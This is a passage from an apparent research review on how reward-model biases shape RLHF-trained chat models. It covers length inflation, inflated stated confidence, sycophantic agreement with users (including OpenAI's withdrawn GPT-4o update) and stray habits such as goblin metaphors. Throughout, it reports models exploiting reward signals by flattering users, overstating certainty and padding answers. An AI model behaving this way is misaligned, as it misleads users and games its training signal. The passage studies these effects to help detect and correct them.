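In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their network has two outputs, and training fits their sum to the raters' choices. Training also pushes one output to correlate with token count and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and keeps the two sets of output weights at right angles. Reinforcement learning then uses only the output trained to be uncorrelated with token count.

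On preference data from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, the remaining output had a correlation of −0.03 with length and an accuracy of 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. However, the correlation that training pushes toward zero is pooled over batches with many prompts, and the corrected model still favored longer answers within pairs. It agreed with raters 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer and 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the corrected model must have picked the longer one in about 73% of them, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model.

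The starting policy, Vicuna-7B, wrote answers averaging 220 tokens. Chen and colleagues trained it with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the reward of the policy's single most likely answer. They varied the KL weight, the learning rate, the clipping of rewards and updates, and the batch size, so each reward model produced many policies of different lengths. They plotted every policy by its average length and by a score based on GPT-4's comparisons of its answers with the starting policy's, and looked at the best score at each length.

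At 210 tokens and above, policies trained on the corrected reward model were better than policies of the same length trained on the ordinary one, even when the ordinary one was given extra tuning and a length penalty. Eight students who rated answers from policies of similar length also preferred the answers from policies trained on the corrected model. Removing the pooled correlation improved longer answers but did not keep answers at their original length, since some of the best policies trained on the corrected model averaged 230, 245 and 260 tokens.

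Results in the sweep also depended on the training settings. A heavier KL weight kept responses shorter but also lowered the win score, and Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing the other settings. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) used the same kind of plot for PPO runs on a version of Llama-3-8B and found the same ordering. Reward models trained with a term against spurious correlations gave better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

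### Runs with newer reward models

The results above come from models that people would now consider small and old, but answers still grow longer in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models using GRPO for 400 steps, with reasoning mode off. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Wang and colleagues had tested for formatting biases. The KL weight was 0.001, and answers were limited to 4,096 tokens in training and 8,192 in the tests.

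| Policy | Test prompts | Tokens before | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Answers became 2.0 to 2.7 times as long. This ratio is about the same as for WebGPT in 2023, but the increase in tokens is up to ten times as large. Length rose throughout training with no sign of levelling off, so the final figures depend on when the run stopped. Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model in their GRPO experiment, but their 256-token limit prevented similar growth.

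The two benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether the longer responses were better. The smaller model's win rate fell on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, but both models' scores rose by a lot on Arena-Hard-Auto, which does not.

GRPO alone doesn't explain the doubling. Li and colleagues also used it to train two reasoning models on mathematics, with a program checking the final answer in place of a reward model. After training, answers were between 21% shorter and 32% longer, depending on the model and the test. They grew on the two easier sets of problems and shrank on the two harder ones. The models and task were different, so this isn't a clean control, but the changes were far smaller than a doubling.

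Changing the reward can change whether responses get longer or shorter, even under the same algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained with plain GRPO and rewarded only for correct final answers wrote shorter and shorter responses, until they had almost no length. When the reward also included points for the reasoning, judged against a list of criteria, with no length penalty, the responses grew until training became unstable.

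*Cliff* (2026) explains when GRPO pushes a policy toward longer answers. GRPO applies an answer's advantage (its reward relative to the group) equally to every token in that answer, so adding up the advantages over all the tokens in a group gives the net push on length. With right-or-wrong rewards, the push is toward longer answers exactly when the group's correct answers are longer on average than its incorrect ones. The paper concludes that a policy can't gain from length unless longer answers are right more often.

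That reassurance does not apply to a learned reward model, where longer answers only have to score higher. The same algebra holds because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the net push on length is proportional to the within-group correlation between length and reward, times the standard deviation of length. The spread of the rewards does not matter because GRPO divides by it. For a GRPO run, the within-prompt correlation on the policy's current answers is therefore a better guide to the initial push than the covariance, which was the better guide for an ideal KL-penalized run. Li and colleagues published length curves but not the correlations needed to test this.

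How an algorithm averages its updates can also change answer length, and a forecast based only on the reward model would not account for this. Some versions divide each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a short answer counts for more. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that correct short answers then get a larger boost per token and incorrect short answers a larger penalty. These effects roughly cancel in GRPO. In GSPO, a variant that limits updates by the probability of the whole answer instead of token by token, correct answers dominate the updates and answers tend to get shorter.

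Dividing by the spread also explains why length penalties are so hard to tune in GRPO. If all the answers in a group get the same score and the trainer subtracts a small amount per token, the only differences in reward come from the penalty. GRPO scales these differences up to the usual size, so in this case a penalty of a thousandth of a point per token has the same effect as one of a full point. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, as the policy quickly shifted to short answers.

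Their alternative maps the reward to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by 1/(1 + α × length/average length in the group). For the chat runs they set α to 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as its group's average gets only about 0.13% less reward than an average-length one. With this penalty, the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto averaged 1,178 tokens instead of 2,343, and its score was slightly higher, at 92.8. Most of its answers were probably scoring close to 1 by then, so the differences within a group were tiny. The reward gap due to length on those answers, measured in points, would have looked negligible, yet GRPO without the penalty still doubled their length.

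## Confidence and agreement in training runs and released chat models

Stated confidence and agreement with the user are harder to follow from the reward model into the trained policy than answer length is. A program can count the tokens in any answer, but to measure these two features, researchers have to ask the policy to rate its confidence as a number or stage a disagreement with it, and the result depends on how they do it. For stated confidence, however, one set of experiments from 2024 comes close to a controlled test.

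### Reward models prefer a higher number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of answer quality. They took RewardBench, a public benchmark of paired better and worse answers, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of every answer. High numbers were random integers from 7 to 10, and low ones from 0 to 3. An instruction before the prompt asked for this number and explained the scale.

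The most useful comparison used two copies of the same answer that differed only in the number. Every reward model tested tended to score the high-number copy above the low-number one, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. The preference varied in strength between reward models, and it was weaker without the instruction. When the researchers put a low number on the better answer and a high number on the worse one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without any numbers.

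These edited pairs are unusually well controlled because only one number changes, so length and tone stay the same. They should predict the direction of drift well, at least for prompts that ask the policy to state a number.

### What PPO did to confidence

Leng and colleagues then trained the open models Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO. Each run made one pass over the same 20,480 prompts, with a starting KL weight of 0.01 for Llama and 0.05 for Mistral. The plain run had no prompts asking for a confidence score, but in a second run a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one. Both runs used an uncorrected reward model. They tested the policies on six sets of questions with known answers, asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 each time.

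The paper concludes that plain PPO made calibration worse, but its results for Llama are more mixed. When Llama answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, calibration error fell on four of the six tests.

Calibration error can fall because accuracy rises, even if average confidence stays the same. If a policy is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is the sum of its published accuracy and calibration error. If some bins are underconfident, that sum is only an upper limit.

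| Llama-3 8B, direct answers | Error, start | Error, plain PPO | Error, PPO with confidence prompts | Confidence, start | Confidence, plain PPO | Confidence, PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Science exams | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
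| Common false beliefs | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

Plain PPO raised the implied average confidence on all six tests, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. On the tests where calibration error fell, accuracy rose by more than confidence. On the common-sense questions, for example, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, while confidence rose by about one point.

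The run with confidence prompts went much further. On school maths and object counting, calibration error and accuracy add up to exactly 100%, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A policy that wrote "10" after every answer would produce these figures. The model's accuracy on school maths was 10.5% because it had no room to write out its working.

The implied confidence also rose under plain PPO on all six tests when Llama reasoned before answering, and on all six when Mistral answered directly. The direction matches the forecast from the edited pairs in all 18 comparisons, but these come from only two training runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 independent successes would be.

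The size of the rise in confidence can make the reward model's preference look weaker than it is. The starting policy already had an average confidence of about 94% across the six tests, so confidence could rise by only about 6 points. Plain PPO produced less than a fifth of that possible rise, and the run with confidence prompts produced about 95% of it.

The gap between the two runs matters more for forecasting. In the plain run, no prompt asked for a confidence number, so the reward model never scored an answer that ended in one. The rise in stated confidence must have come through the shared weights, perhaps because training favoured a more assured manner in general. In the second run, the reward model scored the numbers directly, and the average rise was about five times as large.

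### Changing only the reward model

PPO itself could still have caused the rise in confidence, and testing this requires a run that changes only the reward model. Leng and colleagues did such a run. They took many preference pairs and made two versions of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They fine-tuned the reward model to prefer the high score on better answers and the low score on worse ones, then ran PPO on the same prompts as in the second run.

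With this corrected reward model, Llama's average confidence on direct answers was at most 92%, compared with 94% at the start and 99.7% with the ordinary reward model. Calibration error was lower than the starting policy's on all six tests. The algorithm, prompts and starting policy were the same, so the difference must come from the reward model or from random variation between runs, and the results have no error bars. This is some of the best evidence that a bias found on edited pairs can determine which way a trained policy moves.

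The correction mostly lowered the numbers. It did much less to help the policy tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since AUROC was higher than under plain PPO on only three of the six tests. The researchers also fine-tuned a Mistral model, already trained with DPO, on the same kind of pairs, and its AUROC rose on all six direct-answer tests.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

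new reward = r + 2 (r − m)(s − 0.5).

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer with the number removed, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stated confidence of 0, the new reward is exactly m. With a stated confidence of 10 out of 10, the new reward is twice as far from m as r is, on the same side. High stated confidence therefore raises the reward if the answer scores above the recent average and lowers it if the answer scores below. This method gave the lowest calibration error on five of the six tests.

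One objection is that m averages over different prompts. As the four-answer example showed, raters' choices don't determine how high a reward model scores one prompt's answers relative to another's. A mediocre answer can therefore score above m if its prompt's answers generally score high. The method worked anyway, but m had to be a running average. When the researchers held m fixed at the reward model's average score on an evaluation set, the error and accuracy on school maths again added up to exactly 100%. This is probably because PPO raises scores, so most answers soon score above a fixed m, and the formula then rewards confidence on nearly everything.

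The corrected reward model was also fragile. When Leng and colleagues fine-tuned it on the ordinary preference objective and the confidence correction together, the model still separated better answers from worse ones about as well as before. But the policy trained on it had a higher calibration error than the starting policy on all six tests.

Neither method harmed general quality much. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the starting Llama policy scored 7.34, plain PPO 8.00, the corrected reward model 8.05 and the betting formula 7.87. Doubling the strength of the betting term from 1 to 2 lowered calibration error on most tests but also slightly lowered the MT-Bench score.

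These are small models from 2024, and a number at the end of an answer is a narrow measure of confidence. A policy might learn to write "10" and still hedge in its prose, or write a low number and sound certain. Lamparth and colleagues also saw stated confidence rise in 2026 when they penalized length in a newer setup.

### What raters' choices forecast about agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) followed agreement with the user from raters' choices to a reward model and then to trained policies. This evidence covers more stages than the evidence on confidence, but the findings at each stage match less closely.

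The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, authority, and agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences. A logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from these judgments. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore seem to capture most of what a reward model can learn from this data.

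Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though authority overtook it in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed the predicted preference by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which is a score difference of only 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The effect of this difference depends on the optimization pressure. It multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.27 when τ = 1 and by 11 when τ = 0.1.

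It's hard to say whether this regression predicts that sycophancy will grow, because raters also preferred truthful answers. In most conversations an answer can be both truthful and agreeable, but when the user is wrong, it has to trade one for the other, and sycophancy tests consist of exactly these cases. Like the linear reliance measure, the regression also estimates each feature's effect with the others held fixed, while drift depends on how the features occur together in the policy's own answers.

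### One reward model, two outcomes

Sharma and colleagues went on to optimize against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It had learned partly from the same preference data, and partly from AI judgments about harmlessness. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is the difference in how positive the policy's comments on a text are, depending on whether the user claims to like or dislike it.
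- Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user hints at an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the policy repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, without correcting it.

For best-of-n, the researchers drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as the number of answers grew. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. In a second reinforcement learning run, against an older 52-billion-parameter reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, and mimicry sycophancy had no clear trend.

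A simple forecast that agreement will grow is therefore right for feedback in both training runs and for answers in one of them, but wrong for the two measures that fell under best-of-n. Mimicry is the most awkward result because it fell under best-of-n selection but rose under training with the same reward model.

There are at least two possible reasons for the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. First, the starting policies differed, and the same scores can move two policies in opposite directions if their answers combine features differently. Second, the prompts differed. Best-of-n selected among answers to the poem questions, so it shows what the reward model prefers on those questions. Reinforcement learning used Claude 2's training prompts, and the poem questions only tested the result. Perhaps the reward model mildly favours corrections about poems, while training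 on thousands of other requests made the policy more deferential overall. Sharma and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Their result fits the sign test by Shapira and colleagues, in which best-of-n followed the sign of the reward gap on each group of prompts. It also suggests that reinforcement learning may not follow that sign as closely.

Sycophancy can fall even when the reward model is biased toward it. The researchers made a second scorer by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for honesty and the assistant promised it. Best-of-n with this scorer gave less sycophantic answers than best-of-n with the ordinary reward model. The ordinary reward model ranked some flattering or agreeable answers above more honest ones, but the starting policy was sycophantic enough that selecting answers with this model still reduced sycophancy on two measures.

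### The forecast depends on the comparison answer

Another experiment shows how much a static test depends on which answers are paired. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to two truthful answers. One truthful answer only corrected the user, and the other also explained why the user was wrong.

The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, although on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. A researcher would forecast a sharp rise in sycophancy from the first set of pairs alone, but a fall from the second. The first set isn't a fair test of agreement, because the researchers picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 by a reward model's score, while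 a person wrote the bare correction. Much of the 95% probably reflects the difference in detail and polish.

They then instructed a policy to be sycophantic and ran best-of-n on its answers, with n up to 4,096. Selecting with the reward model made the answers more truthful on average. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic at the largest n, compared with about 25% under an ideal scorer that always prefers the truthful answer. In that remaining 25%, apparently none of the policy's 4,096 answers refuted the misconception, so no scorer could have selected one that did.

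### Agreement may start before the reward model

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and they suspected that earlier stages of training were responsible. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) checked this across 13 public checkpoints from five model families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The checkpoints run from base models, which have had only their initial training on text, through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released version.

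The study found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One is giving up a stated answer after the user disputes it. Base models mostly don't do this, but every checkpoint with any further training does. When the user's objection names an alternative answer, most of these checkpoints give up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

This does not show that reward models cause capitulation, because later training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no reward model is involved. If the model already capitulates after that stage, the reward model's bias can predict at most whether the habit gets stronger or weaker. Sharma and colleagues didn't track capitulation in their optimization experiments. They measured it only in finished assistants, which changed their first answer when asked "Are you sure?" between 32% (GPT-4) and 86%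 (Claude 1.3) of the time.

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five different ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and note that researchers haven't evaluated whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Even within one study, the three measures that Sharma and colleagues tracked changed differently.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers of commercial chat models train with far more data and more reward signals than any of these experiments used, and they sometimes publish an account when something goes wrong. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after the model began to validate almost anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training changes behind the update.

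OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of fresher data and of memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

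Simple arithmetic reproduces this. If the total reward is a sum of signals, the total reward gap is the sum of their gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing signals score agreeable answers 0.20 lower on average. Adding a new signal that favours them by 0.15 leaves a total gap of −0.05, and a different change worth 0.10 leaves −0.10, so each passes if a developer tests it alone. With both, the gap is +0.05, and under weak pressure the drift changes direction. Forecasting the drift here requires measuring the total reward, because even a perfect measurement of one signal isn't enough.

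The update still did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in its live comparison with users. Such comparisons include the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward signal. If users tend to approve of flattery, both the training signal and the test favor it, and a more flattering model will look like a better one. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

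The only warning came from expert testers who thought the model felt off. Nobody had asked the testers to check for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It now plans to treat such behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

The case is at best suggestive evidence about reward models. The thumbs signal is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can measure how strongly it favors agreement on a set of test pairs. OpenAI shipped the signal alongside other changes, and its post describes no run that omitted only the signal. The rollback doesn't isolate the signal's effect either, because it restored the whole previous version. OpenAI had also reduced much of the problem on the Sunday night before the rollback by editing the system prompt,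 the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. How sycophantic users found the model therefore depended partly on its instructions as well as its training.

### Goblins

A later case allows a cleaner comparison, between one ChatGPT personality and the rest of ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose, in which a reward had unintentionally favoured such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

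A summary on another website, also titled *Where the goblins came from*, reports that the Nerdy reward scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. If this second-hand figure is accurate, the reward gap had the right sign in most of those datasets. The summary also says that the Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, so some of the 78-fold difference must be due to the prompt.

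The difference between modes is still better evidence than the before-and-after comparison for GPT-4o, since both kinds of answer came from the same model at the same time. The Decoder describes a feedback loop in training that spread the habit to other modes. A forecast based on measuring the Nerdy reward on Nerdy prompts would have correctly predicted goblins in that mode, but would have missed the third of mentions that came from other modes.

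In practice, nobody would have made the forecast, because no one had listed creature metaphors as a feature to check. Their use grew over several model generations before OpenAI looked for a cause. OpenAI stopped offering the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

Post-mortems like these also can't be used to estimate how often a measured bias correctly predicts drift. Developers begin with a habit that has already appeared and search through their reward signals for one that favours it. With enough signals, they have a fair chance of finding one even if that signal had little to do with the habit. They are also unlikely to publish cases where a biased reward changed nothing or where they couldn't explain a habit, and an estimate would need to include both.

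### Where the kinds of evidence agree

The experiments and the post-mortems agree most clearly on the direction of change when training rewards the feature directly. Leng and colleagues found a reward model bias towards high numbers, and confidence rose to nearly 100% when the training prompts asked for numbers. OpenAI found a reward that favoured creature words, which were most common in the mode where that reward applied. The causal claim is much stronger for Leng and colleagues' result, because a corrected reward model reversed the change.

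The evidence on agreement with the user supports a weaker claim. Raters somewhat favour agreement, feedback sycophancy rose in both training runs that Sharma and colleagues followed, and OpenAI suspects that user ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic. But other measures of agreement fell or stayed level when models were trained with reward models that had been trained on similar data.

Features also spread to prompts where they were not rewarded. Llama's stated confidence rose a little in a run where it was never requested, and goblins appeared in modes without the Nerdy reward. The rise in mimicry during Claude 2's training may be another example. The covariance formula treats each prompt separately and has no term for this spread, so a developer who relies on it should also test the trained policy on prompts unlike those in training.

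## Biases that static pairs do not show

Nobody at OpenAI had thought to test for goblins. But even a developer who tests for the right feature can find no preference for it and then train a policy that uses it in half of its answers. This can happen in several unrelated ways, and a check that catches one will often miss the others.

### Lists in 8% of the data and half of the answers

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained policies with PPO for 20,000 steps and tracked how surface features of the answers changed. In Anthropic's preference data on helpful conversation, which they used for one task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Raters showed no overall preference for lists, so a forecast based on their choices would have predicted no drift. After PPO, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

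Eisenstein and colleagues think that training leads a policy to write kinds of answers that the preference data did not cover, and that the reward models all make the same mistake on them. A single assistant wrote the answers in the data, so the reward models were trained on lists only for the kinds of question where that assistant used them, but the policy can write a list in reply to any question.

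A small reward advantage for lists could also explain their rise from 8% to 50% of answers. That rise multiplies the odds of a list by 11.5. With this run's KL weight of τ = 0.05, the formula for the ideal policy gives the same increase if every list scores just 0.12 points above every other answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.12 means that raters choose the list 53% of the time. Telling 53% from an even split reliably takes about 2,000 pairs with exactly one list, or about 14,000 comparisons when 8% of answers contain lists. Scoring edited pairs would reveal the gap sooner, but it would look harmless unless it were divided by τ.

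The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a small, constant gap is responsible, doubling τ to 0.1 should cut the share of lists to about 23%. The researchers trained policies on this task at seven KL weights, so they could have checked this, but their published curves for lists use τ = 0.05.

The warning signs varied across the other tasks. Raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more from the post. PPO against the average of five reward models doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest passage they shared with the post. The raters' preferences matched the direction of both changes, but even the summaries they preferred were much shorter than the ones the trained policy wrote.

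The last task, summarizing news articles, used no preference data. The scorer judged only whether the article supported the summary, a skill it had learned from a general collection of texts and claims. It was right on 87% to 91% of held-out examples, depending on its size. During PPO the summaries quickly became shorter and lost most of their numbers, presumably because a short, vague summary contains little that could be wrong. This happened with all five scorers in the comparison. Nobody could have predicted the shorter summaries from the scorers' accuracy on general claims.

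Eisenstein and colleagues chose these features by hand after seeing how different the trained policies' answers looked, so their results show that large drift can follow weak or absent warning signs, but not how often this happens.

### A length correction that worked only on average

Even when the test answers are suitable, the statistic can be wrong. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a length correction published by Huang and colleagues. The correction fits a smooth curve of score against length over all answers to all prompts, then subtracts the curve's value from each answer's score.

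For the re-test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers applied the correction to four leading reward models and one older one. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction worked on the measure it targets. However, best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and the within-prompt correlations did not show the same improvement.

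| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

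On AlpacaEval, all four leading reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five reward models ended up favouring longer answers, and the correlation was again stronger for the four leading ones. Only the older model's correlation moved closer to zero on both sets of prompts.

The example with a factual question and an essay prompt shows how this can happen. The longer answer to each prompt scored 0.2 lower, but the essay prompt had longer answers and higher scores, so a straight line through all four answers rises by 0.28 per hundred tokens. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to zero but widens the gap between the longer and shorter answer to each prompt from −0.2 to −0.48. With a KL penalty at τ = 1, the policy would then shorten its answers by 12 tokens instead of 5. The correction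 makes the drift worse because it removes a difference between prompts that training never acted on.

On GSM8K the pooled curve probably falls with length instead of rising, because long solutions mostly belong to hard problems, and a small policy's answers to hard problems tend to get low scores. Subtracting a falling curve gives extra points to the longer of two solutions to the same problem.

All of these correlations are fairly small, and correcting for them had little effect. Lamparth and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers, with and without the correction. In length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval, the picks made with the correction won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the picks fell by 3.6 points for one reward model and changed by less than a point for the others. The correction was left at its default strength, although Huang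 and colleagues had found that a stronger setting worked best on one benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues measured the quality of the picks but not their length, so the re-test doesn't confirm that length changed as the within-prompt correlations would predict.

They ran the same test on a correction by Fein and colleagues, which looks for length in the reward model's activations by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. The correction moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval, and the picks won more than half of the comparisons for four of them. For the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the picks won 46.2%, even though the correlation had shrunk to −0.011. A length correction can evidently lower quality even when it reduces length bias as intended.

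### Features that come with better answers

A feature can also spread when the reward model has no preference for it, if the policy's better answers tend to contain it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that best-of-n made a keyword more common even when the reward model had no bias toward it, because the answers containing the keyword were better. This works like the two-feature model, with quality in place of length and the keyword in place of confidence.

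Edited pairs can't reveal this kind of drift, because editing removes the link between the feature and quality. Retraining the reward model on more balanced pairs wouldn't help either, since its scores are already right. To detect the drift, a developer has to compare the scores of the policy's unedited answers that have the feature with those that don't.

### Reward models that agree until the policy moves

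In their main experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models can differ when they perform about the same on test data. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On the two tasks with preference data, the standard deviation of the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs was under one percentage point.

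Yet two reward models built on different copies usually picked different answers when choosing the best of 16. The largest of these models picked the same answer on 43.6% of prompts in the conversation task, compared with 6% for picking at random. Reward models that shared a copy and differed only in their fine-tuning seed agreed on 54.7%.

Their disagreement is smaller when measured in reward. When one of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher than an average summary. Reward models built on other copies scored the same choice 1.68 higher than average, which is 76% of that gain. The share was also 76% at n = 2. A constant share of 76% would be expected if the scores of two such reward models were roughly normal and had a correlation of about 0.76 within a prompt. Increasing n in best-of-n widens the disagreement only in proportion to the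 gain.

On the summarization task, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of PPO and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Average agreement fell during training, and it fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower between reward models built on different copies of the base model. For the smallest reward models on the conversation task, lowering the KL penalty weight τ from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the average score from a larger evaluator from 1.43 to −0.35. For the largest reward models, the same change raised the score from 1.59 to 2.32.

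The same differences appear in individual features. The list experiment used five reward models built on different copies, with almost equal test accuracy. Three of them brought the policy to about 50% lists and the other two to a smaller share, which their test accuracy would not have predicted. Some of the difference may be chance variation between PPO runs, since the paper shows only one curve for each reward model.

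Averaging the five scores improved quality. With the largest reward models, it raised the rate at which best-of-64 summaries beat the starting policy's summaries from 85.3% to 90.0%. But the policy trained on the averaged score also wrote lists about half the time. Averaging cancels errors that differ between reward models, but not the ones most of them share.

The evaluator can have the same blind spots as the reward model used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on that data, they found more cases in which the policy's win rate fell as its KL divergence grew.

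### The same reward model with another starting policy

A reward model may pass a test with one policy and fail it with another. In the two-feature model, the same scores could raise or lower confidence, depending on the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues have proved that, in general, no score computed on a fixed set of answers can determine the outcome in such cases.

The evidence from real training runs is mostly about quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares its scores with the results of best-of-n and PPO. Some of the reward models came from the same family as the policy, the open Tulu models, and were trained on similar prompts. The others, which came from another family or were trained on unfamiliar prompts, scored high on the benchmark and did well under best-of-n, but lagged behind the first group under PPO.

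This is a problem for anyone who uses best-of-n to predict the effects of training with less compute. Best-of-n returns answers that the reference policy already writes, so a reward model trained on little text like the policy's may still rank them sensibly. PPO moves the policy further, to answers that the reward model may score inaccurately. The mismatched group differs in both model family and prompts, so we can't tell from this result which difference matters more.

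There is less evidence about features. Sharma and colleagues found that, with the same reward model, models repeated a user's mistake less often under best-of-n sampling but more often as reinforcement learning progressed. The two experiments used different prompts as well as different starting policies, so the starting policies may not explain the difference.

### Accuracy as a forecast of quality

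Most benchmarks summarize a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way as people or another trusted source. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers to the training prompts. Accuracy on a benchmark's prompts and answers may therefore be misleading.

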